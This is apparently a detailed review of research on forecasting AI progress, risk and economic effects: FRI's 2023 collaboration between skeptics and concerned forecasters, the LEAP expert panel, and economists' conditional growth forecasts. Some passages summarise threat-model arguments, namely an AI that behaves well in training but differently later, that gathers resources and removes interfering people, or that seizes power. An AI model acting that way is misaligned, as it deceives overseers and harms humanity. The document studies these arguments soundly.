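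The groups disagreed most about AI causing extinction without human misuse. The median skeptic was more worried about misuse that makes life much worse than at least three-quarters of the concerned group were. This result doesn't fit the idea that the groups differ in their general sense of danger, though such a difference might explain why some of the tournament's participants gave high estimates across several risks and others gave low ones. The skeptics also had little doubt that AI could do great harm. Several considered their own estimates of extinction risk alarmingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

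In McAleese's terms, the concerned group treated AI mainly as a step risk, with most of the danger around one transition this century. The skeptics' forecasts look more like a state risk of about 0.1% a year until 2200, and less after that. About half of the total risk they forecast falls before 2200, long before their median date for displacement, so they apparently thought AI could do enormous damage without taking over.

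I don't put much weight on the exact degree of convergence. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead. When people know almost nothing about a period, their forecasts may converge on moderate numbers without the people agreeing about what will happen.

### Four long-run disagreements

Rosenberg and colleagues name four long-run sources of the dispute: how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. They identified these mainly by reading participants' arguments and didn't measure how much each contributes.

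The skeptics tended to expect that dangerous AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs. A skeptic with the alias Gus doubted that scaling up existing models would be enough. Ume, a concerned participant who put the risk of catastrophe at 60%, doubted it too, but thought more computing power would suffice if researchers also combined existing methods cleverly. As in the survey of NLP researchers, people could be very worried without believing that scaling alone would be enough.

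Skeptics argued that an AI could have a huge variety of goals, few of which would require killing everyone, and that training on human data would probably give it some human values. Concerned participants replied that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere. They also worried that an AI could learn to behave well in training without learning the intended goal, and then act differently in new situations.

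Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other skeptics would consider that high. But Gus put the overall risk at 0.5%. Gus must therefore have given the remaining steps, such as the AI arriving in time and succeeding, a combined chance of about 1 in 30. Most of Gus's doubt was about those steps rather than about whether the AI would seek extinction.

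The argument about whether AI could kill everyone depended on how much an AI could change the world first. One skeptic mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic city reachable only by air or sea. A concerned participant thought an AI could spend years winning public support for changes that left few people living in places so hard to reach.

One skeptic compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when AI does something harmful. Concerned participants pointed to weak international action on nuclear weapons and climate change, and said that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. The groups' near-term forecasts seem to conflict with these arguments, since the concerned group thought mandatory US testing of AI systems by 2030 was far more likely than the skeptics did. The forecasts and arguments are compatible if skeptics expected governments to act only after serious harm,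 and didn't expect such harm by 2030.

### Two ways of reasoning about the unprecedented

Rosenberg and colleagues thought a difference in worldview lay behind these arguments. The skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. In their view, new technologies take time to spread, people react to problems, and detailed theories about the future tend to fail because reality is more complicated. They considered extinction unlikely because it would require a long series of things to go wrong.

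The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They thought people could suffer the same fate once AI is much more capable than people. In their view, past rates of change are a poor guide to something so new, so forecasters have to rely more on theory. They also thought that survival, rather than extinction, requires a long series of things to go right.

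A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". The choice between them can greatly change the estimate. In an invented example, if extinction requires four things to go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If survival requires three things to go right and each has a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. Those results are close to the two groups' medians, and neither set of inputs looks extreme. The two methods must give the same answer for the same person if applied correctly. But the forecaster has to estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and can easily leave out other routes to the same outcome.

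The clearest example comes from a call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant. Blake agreed that current AI safeguards didn't seem sufficient and wasn't sure anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't understand how Blake still put the risk at around one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of room for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley, who saw no reason to expect nearly all the unforeseen possibilities to be good for humans, asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley thought forecasts couldn't settle most of their disagreements.

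This conversation is good evidence that a difference in worldview separated those two people, because they agreed on much of the specific case for danger. The evidence about the groups as a whole is weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the worldviews from forum posts, calls and a closing survey, in which three skeptics named the long chain of necessary events as their main disagreement with the other side. They describe their account as observations because a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope.

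The claim that the difference goes beyond AI is also untested, because the study only observed participants reasoning about AI. David Mathers raised this problem in a comment on the post by Jhrosenberg and colleagues. If concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, they are at least consistent, whether or not they are right, but if they trust them only about AI, they could be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

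Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, offered a less personal explanation. People who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, which usually takes an argument with several steps, while people who predict continuity can point to the historical record. If he is right, the same people might swap styles of argument on a different subject, and the difference would not reflect a general worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues want to study whether the difference persists in other debates, which would help decide between these explanations.

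Personality is another possible explanation. Skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest they may be more conscientious, while some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Participants did not take a personality test. The skeptics had come from a long forecasting tournament, which probably favours people who meet deadlines.

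### Why peers' opinions mattered

Each group's top question about 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because peers' changes of mind are a sign of new evidence. But people could also be deferring to their peers or trying to fit in (normative influence).

Some of what participants wrote supports the informational explanation. Gus said that if alignment researchers changed their minds, the effect would depend on their reasons. But the skeptic who doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher seems to have deferred to them. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by showing participants the evidence first and then revealing what their peers had concluded. If those conclusions matter only as a sign of evidence, they should have little further effect.

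The finding that each group trusted only its own side is weaker than it appears, because FRI asked about each group moving in only one direction. It asked about superforecasters becoming more worried and alignment researchers becoming less worried, so participants considered only allies moving toward the other side or opponents moving toward theirs. People may simply find an ally's change of mind more informative than an opponent's. A fairer test would also ask skeptics how they'd react if alignment researchers doubled their risk estimates.

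The superforecaster question also had the most inconsistent answers. FRI had to discard four sets of answers, which left seven skeptics and six concerned participants. Still, Gus's explanation suggests that distrust partly explains the result. Gus thought alignment researchers reasoned very differently, and saw little reason to follow them later if they weren't convincing now.

### Selection and definitions

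Commenters on the post by Jhrosenberg and colleagues disagreed about what the skeptics' resistance shows. Mathers thought it was a bad sign for an argument if careful people with no obvious bias spent many hours on it and remained unpersuaded. Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, replied that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed. Their forecasting records were also mostly on short-term geopolitical questions, and several participants in the concerned group had records at least as good.

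Mathers accepted the point about selection, but noted that FRI hadn't chosen the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament for their views on AI, and that they hadn't changed their forecasts much either. That helps Mathers's case, but the comparison is limited because many of the tournament's participants barely debated AI. Sanders added that the skeptics could still have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates, so the fact that they mostly didn't is some evidence.

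The small change in beliefs may not be much evidence, because beliefs often change little even when adversaries run experiments together. Among the scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. FRI's participants mostly exchanged arguments and had few new facts to respond to.

Greenblatt's main criticism was that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI. AIs that seized power might run a booming economy and keep some people alive. Humanity would then have lost control of its future, but the outcome wouldn't meet FRI's definition.

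Rosenberg answered that FRI had wanted a broader definition but struggled to write clear criteria for it, and that its concerned advisers thought the narrower one would cover enough of the risk. The wider list of bad outcomes only partly solves the problem, because it also excludes an AI takeover that left people numerous and fairly content. The displacement question comes closest, but it also counts futures that people would freely choose. The study therefore can't show how far apart the groups were on permanent loss of control, which is what some of the people most worried about AI fear.

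With only eleven people on each side, it is hard to tell how many worldviews there were. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements within each group suggest many sets of views about AI risk rather than two. Vincent and Stella, for instance, were both in the concerned group but drew opposite conclusions from explosive growth. The skeptics might have shared a way of reasoning, or they might have reached low numbers for several unrelated reasons.

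## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 2025: do the camps exist among experts at large?

If the skeptics and the concerned participants of 2023 came from two natural camps, similar camps should appear among experts who were not selected for their opinions. FRI can now check this with data from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of AI experts that it began in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. So far, the experts disagree widely, and their professions explain little of the disagreement. FRI has not published an analysis of whether people who expect fast progress on one question also expect it on the others.

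### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three surveys, or waves. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one wave, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. FRI looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff at leading AI companies and members of think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

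Each wave has five or six questions, and participants write rationales for their answers. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and FRI gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. FRI requires panelists to answer all or nearly all of the questions, so researchers can compare the same person's answers on different subjects.

A correlation between two beliefs would mean more here than in the 2023 study, where FRI deliberately recruited people with opposite views on risk. But recruitment could also distort these results. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on FRI's lists took part. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the experts FRI originally set out to survey, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. To correct for this, FRI gives more weight to underrepresented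 groups, which Murphy and colleagues report hardly changed the overall forecasts.

That check is also weak evidence about camps. FRI had recruited the 2023 concerned group partly from the effective altruism community. If everyone on the panel with ties to that community had given faster-than-median forecasts, the weighting, which cut their share from 28% to 12%, should have lowered the median by about a third of a standard deviation, by a rough calculation. At least half of the actual shifts were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. But FRI also gave lab employees more weight, which may have pushed the medians back up.

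### Profession explains little

Murphy and colleagues tested whether economists doubt AI progress and AI company employees expect a lot of it, as their reputations suggest. They compared each pair of professions on 68 forecasts for which it was clear whether a higher number meant more progress or less. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, which they consider similar. The small excess is hard to interpret because the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, so one real difference could count several times.

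With about 70 people in each group, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more, so the tests could have missed some real differences. But profession can't explain much of the disagreement, because even a gap of half a standard deviation would account for only about 5% of the variation among the people in the two groups.

The panel could have missed a distinctive view among people building the most advanced systems, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

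Superforecasters and experts also mostly agreed. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Some differences were large. The median expert thought self-driving vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. This pattern doesn't fit a simple division between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress.

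FRI's summary of a later wave also described superforecasters as bullish about when AI would match their own forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the word "bullish". Good Judgment maintains a list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

These findings are compatible with the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about extinction than about near-term technology. LEAP's first three waves covered capabilities, investment, adoption and social impact, but included no questions about extinction.

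### Wide disagreement and wide uncertainty

This table shows how far apart the experts were. A quarter of them gave the "low" figure or less, and a quarter gave the "high" figure or more. The last column shows how uncertain individual experts were, using the median of their own 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Forecast | Low | Median | High | Typical expert's own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9% | 18% | 30% | 9% to 28% |
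| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 8% to 35% |
| Sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 10% to 43% |
| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | Not asked |

On the first three questions, a typical expert's own range was almost as wide as the spread of opinion among experts. Murphy and colleagues calculated this balance across all the questions on which people gave a range. They fitted a probability curve to each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, pooled the curves and divided the total variance in two:

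total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's means

The first part is within-forecaster uncertainty, or how wide a range of outcomes one person considers possible. The second is between-forecaster disagreement, or how far apart people's central forecasts are. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each forecast then has a variance of 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average, so the variance of the means is also 100. Each part therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 200.

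The actual split for experts was close to that, with 51% of the variation coming from disagreement and 49% from individual uncertainty. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. These percentages depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, because FRI didn't ask about the most extreme outcomes. Some of the apparent disagreement is noise.

The 51% would be the same whether the same experts gave the high forecasts on every question or different experts did each time, so it is not evidence of clustering.

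The spread of answers to a single question could at least reveal two separate groups. Experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. A tenth of them put it at 15% or less, and another tenth at 95% or more. Together with the figures in the table, these answers look much more like an even spread from doubt to near certainty than two camps with a gap between them, but five points on a distribution can't rule out two overlapping groups.

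### The missing analysis

Murphy and colleagues define a "school of thought" as a cluster of similar responses to a set of forecasting questions. In November 2025, they still planned to search for such clusters and then identify near-term questions on which the schools disagree. Their paper does not report correlations between answers to different questions, and neither do FRI's summaries of Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10, the last of which ended in July 2026. No published results therefore show whether panelists who expect fast progress in capabilities also expect fast adoption, large social effects or more risk.

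Wave 9 does show that experts connect faster AI progress with greater danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panelists' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These conditional estimates don't show whether the experts who think rapid progress is likely are also the more worried ones.

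We can estimate how strong a link those figures alone would create. Suppose two experts accept the 2% and the 10%, and treat anything short of rapid progress as slow. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 4.4%. Even someone certain of rapid progress would have an overall estimate only five times as high as someone certain of slow progress. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament was slightly more than fivefold for the same kind of catastrophe. Large differences in risk estimates would therefore require people to disagree about how dangerous a given pace of progress is.

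The panel's experts also seem less worried than the tournament's AI experts, who gave a median of 12% without assuming rapid progress. This is probably partly because the tournament attracted many people from the effective altruism community. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and the two studies took place four years apart. Still, the large gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 may not have been typical of experts at large.

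Superforecasters rated at least one kind of harm as more likely than experts did. In Wave 9, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

Experts also connected faster progress with some large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. But panelists expected the pace of progress to make little difference to people's satisfaction with their lives. Someone who expects rapid progress thus has reason to be both more hopeful and more afraid, as many respondents to the earlier surveys were.

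The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could test for clusters directly by checking whether panelists' forecasts of AI capabilities predict their answers on adoption, social impact and catastrophe. It counted 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.2. Using the catastrophe estimates that assume slow or rapid progress would remove part of the arithmetic link between timelines and risk. Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause, so researchers could separate worry about AI from general pessimism.

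*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may also help distinguish real changes of mind from random variation. Wave 8 repeated one question from Wave 1, nine months earlier. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves would give a cautious estimate of reliability, because both random variation and real changes of mind would lower it.

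### What separates fast from slow forecasters

Murphy and colleagues also compared the rationales of people with high and low forecasts on each question. Several disagreements recurred, including whether recent trends would continue. Panelists with high forecasts extended those trends, while those with low forecasts often expected an S-curve, in which fast early growth levels off. Of two experts who considered roughly the same period since the release of ChatGPT, one thought it gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, and the other thought AI had already improved immensely and might soon be highly autonomous.

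Another recurring disagreement resembled the dispute over scaling. On the Millennium Prize question, most people with high forecasts thought that improved versions of current language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools and human collaborators. Many with low forecasts thought that such problems would require new kinds of AI. Similarly, in the rationales about the general speed of progress, forecasters who expected slow progress often said that even moderate progress would need a fundamental change in the technology.

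Fast forecasters also tended to describe feedback loops, such as AI improving AI, or robotaxis collecting data that make them safer and allow more of them on the road. Slow forecasters pointed to obstacles outside the software, including energy, regulation and the time large institutions take to change. Their arguments resemble those of the 2023 skeptics, who thought the world usually changes slowly.

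These recurring themes are consistent with two schools of thought but don't show that the schools exist. Murphy and colleagues grouped the rationales by question, so the people who expected an S-curve in mathematics may not be the ones who expected obstacles to robotaxis.

Other reasons had little to do with a general view of AI, so even an expert who expected very capable AI could give a low forecast. Low forecasts for AI-discovered drugs often rested on how long regulators take to approve any drug. Many panelists with low forecasts on the Millennium Prize question thought success by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible because at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award of the prize. Some panelists also read "substantially assist" more strictly than others.

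Conversely, people can give similar forecasts for different reasons. Wave 4, which ran from November to December 2025, asked about AI research and development and the companies behind it. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 86. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed the rapid construction and high company valuations to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people.

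If the first group is right, construction could stop when investors lose confidence, while the second group would expect large changes in the economy. A cluster analysis of the data-centre forecasts alone would put both groups in the same cluster. FRI would need to combine the forecasts with the rationales to distinguish them, as Murphy and colleagues plan to do.

### The dispute over the scenario question

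Critics raised two main objections to a first-wave question that might seem ideal for sorting experts into fast and slow groups. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow.

Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this scenario was close to AGI and might lead people to treat substantial progress as the minimum.

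Connacher Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers progress below the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario. Other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer. Calling the slow scenario close to AGI seems exaggerated, since its AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. The scenario's programming requirement also soon looked less ambitious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about three hours.

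But Murphy's reply doesn't rule out that the descriptions influenced people's answers. To test that, FRI would have to give some panelists a lower starting point. Another commenter, tobycrisford, pointed out that the question mixes disagreement about what AI can already do with disagreement about how fast it will improve.

The second criticism was that FRI had reported the predicted percentages of panelists as probabilities. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should expect nearly all the volcanologists to say yes or nearly all to say no, so the share they predict doesn't show how likely they think an eruption is.

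The blogger titotal worked through the arithmetic. Here is a simpler example. Suppose you give rapid progress a 20% chance, and you expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share you expect is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), which is your best answer because FRI penalised squared errors. If it had penalised absolute errors, your best answer would be 10%. Both answers differ from the 20% chance you give rapid progress.

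Panelists may also have understood the question in different ways. The superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread it, and titotal suspected that many others had too. The scenario descriptions took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

Murphy at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, but FRI later corrected the wording in its paper. Ezra Karger defended the question itself. He argued that FRI can score predictions about a panel and reward accuracy, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also noted that each of the paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the paper as a whole and suggested asking for people's own probabilities as well as their predictions about the panel.

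That change would matter for finding schools of thought. Two experts who both answered 30% might have very different expectations about AI, because one might have given a probability while the other guessed how colleagues would vote. This confusion would probably make experts' views on the speed of AI progress look less closely related to their other beliefs than they are. Until FRI asks for the probabilities directly, forecasts of specific capabilities are a better measure of how fast someone expects AI to advance.

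## Economic forecasts, 2025 to 2026: is the dispute about AI or about its effects?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared 14 of these estimates and concluded that forecasters disagree much more about how far AI will advance than about economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists and AI experts and concluded the reverse.

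If Cunningham is right, a person's view of AI progress largely determines their view of the economy, so growth forecasts belong in the same cluster as timelines. But if Karger and colleagues are right, two people can agree about when AI will reach a given level and still expect very different economies.

### Fourteen forecasts and what they assume about AI

Twelve of the 14 forecasts put AI's contribution to growth between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two, the only ones that allow AI to automate nearly everything, are far higher. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled full automation within 20 years and got growth of about 18% a year. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, produces growth of about 30% a year by 2035.

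Korinek and Suh's work is good support for Cunningham, because they varied the assumptions about AI but kept the economic model the same. In that model, assuming full automation within 20 years raised growth about tenfold.

The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI can do 20% of the tasks in the US economy and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will pay off within ten years. Labour costs on those tasks fall by an average of 27%. Since wages are only part of total costs, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. The calculation doesn't allow for improvements in AI, as Cunningham complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025).

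Cunningham made the same complaint about Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, but the difference does not come from assumptions about future AI progress. The gap is also only 0.6 points, which is tiny compared with the jump to 18% or 30%. Assumptions about AI therefore explain most of the full range of forecasts, but much less of the range among conventional ones.

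The comparison also has a more basic limit, because a model's output may not match what its authors believe. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, who does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil expects growth that fast to come later and allows for the model being wrong. Comparing models can show which assumptions matter, but researchers have to ask people to find out what they believe.

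Cunningham had already noticed that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic trends. Cunningham thought such forecasts could still be compatible with dramatic effects if forecasters were unsure or disagreed about AI progress. Conditional forecasts can test that explanation.

### What the survey asked

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

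They used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios from LEAP, but asked for probabilities directly, which avoids the confusion critics found in LEAP's version. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, which may be well ahead of what people use it for.

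On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. A quarter of them put rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and a quarter at 20% or more. The other groups' averages for rapid progress were close to that of the economists, at 16.1% for AI experts, 12.6% for superforecasters and 18.1% for the public.

Respondents then forecast the economy based on their actual beliefs (the unconditional forecast) and again under each scenario. The next table gives median forecasts for yearly US economic growth and for labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

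| Group | Growth 2025–29 | If rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If rapid | Participation 2050 | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. That would be a large change for a rich country and make the US economy 25% bigger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. But the resulting growth rate would still be far below the 18% or 30% in the models that assume full automation. If AI this capable would add only a point, it is less surprising that participants in the 2023 collaboration found ordinary growth a poor guide to AI risk.

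The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, lists the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an ageing population, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some thought growth would suffer if AI drove many people out of work. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

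These are mainly disagreements about how economies absorb technology. They support Karger and colleagues' conclusion, but written reasons can't show how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread in forecasts.

### Dividing the variance into four

To measure that, Karger and colleagues extended the calculation that LEAP's researchers had used to separate disagreement from individual uncertainty. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents had given ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecasts. They then used the law of total variance:

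total variance = E[Var(Y given S and F)] + E[Var(E[Y given S and F] given S)] + E[Var(M given F)] + Var(E[M given F])

Here Y is the outcome, such as growth, S is the scenario, and F is a forecaster picked at random. M is the group's average forecast for whichever scenario happens. E means an average and Var a variance. In order, the four terms measure:

- how unsure each person is about growth within a given scenario
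- how far apart people's forecasts for the same scenario are
- how unsure each person is about which scenario will happen
- how far apart people's probabilities for the scenarios are

Cunningham's view implies that the fourth term should be larger than the second. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary people forecasting growth in 2030.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
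| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if rapid (standard deviation) | 8% (0.9) | 6% (0.9) |
| Growth otherwise (standard deviation) | 2% (0.6) | 2.4% (0.6) |

On average, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. Because A considers it four times as likely as B does, A's forecast gets 80% of the weight in that scenario, and average growth there is 7.6%. In the other scenario, A's forecast gets 40% of the weight and average growth is 2.24%, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

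The first term averages the squared standard deviations over the scenarios: 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.47.

For the second term, the variance between the two people is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)², or 0.64, if progress is rapid. Otherwise it is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2)², or about 0.04. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.19.

The third term depends on each person's uncertainty about the scenario. For A it is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36², or 6.90, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36², or 2.59. The average is 4.74.

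We calculate the fourth term by applying each person's probabilities to the group's average forecasts. A's probabilities imply growth of 4.38% and B's imply 2.78%. Each is 0.80 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance is about 0.65.

The total is 6.05. Disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 11% of it, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios makes up 3%, so this imaginary pair fits Cunningham's view. The method can therefore support either side. The economists' real answers, in the last four columns below, are very different from this pair's.

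| Share of total variance | Example | Growth 2030 | Growth 2050 | Participation 2030 | Participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

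For growth to 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about which scenario will happen. For participation in 2050, the ratio is about 200.

But most of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure what would happen even if they knew how fast AI had advanced, rather than from either kind of disagreement. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–49 were 1% and 7%. With ranges that wide, the forecasts of two economists whose best guesses are 3% and 4% would largely overlap. The only exception was the AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounted for 62% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 34%.

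Disagreement about AI progress explains a tiny share of the disagreement about growth, partly because economists forecast similar growth across the scenarios. Their average forecasts for 2030 differed by about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the combined slow and moderate one, by a rough calculation from the published shares. Economists could therefore disagree a lot about which scenario will happen without disagreeing much about growth.

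The result for 2030 is therefore hard to overturn by finding more disagreement about rapid progress. Suppose 14% of the economists had been certain that rapid progress would happen and the rest certain that it wouldn't, with the average forecast for each scenario unchanged. Even then, disagreement about the scenario would account for 5.1% of the variance, about a third of the share for disagreement within scenarios.

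### Do timelines and economic views go together?

The four shares don't show whether economists who expect faster AI progress also expect larger economic effects. Karger and colleagues checked by splitting respondents at the sample's median probability of rapid progress. The table gives the medians for economists.

| Economists' forecast | Rapid progress less likely | Rapid progress more likely |
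|---|---|---|
| Growth 2025–29 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Growth 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2025–29, if rapid | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth 2045–49, if rapid | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Participation 2030 | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Participation 2050 | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| Participation 2050, if rapid | 54.3% | 56.0% |

Economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely expected slightly higher growth, but their answers overlapped heavily with those of economists who thought it less likely. Some of the difference is expected, because the first group should give the high-growth scenario more weight in their unconditional forecasts.

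The employment forecasts give less support for a cluster. If people who expect fast AI progress also tend to expect mass job losses, the economists who considered rapid progress more likely should have forecast lower participation than the other economists. They did for 2030, by one point, but for 2050 their forecast was two points higher. With only 25 to 37 economists on each side, these differences could easily be noise. Superforecasters who thought rapid progress more likely had the same median growth forecast as other superforecasters in both periods. Members of the public who thought it more likely expected lower growth than the rest of the public.

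Splitting respondents by their growth forecasts did reveal a cluster. Sixteen of the 66 economists with usable answers expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 if progress is rapid. The median forecast for participation in 2050, also under rapid progress, was 46.6% among those in this high-growth group who gave one and 58% among the other economists. The middle halves of the two groups' forecasts don't overlap (36% to 50% against 51% to 60%). Among superforecasters the medians were 30% and 59%, though only ten superforecasters were in the high-growth group.

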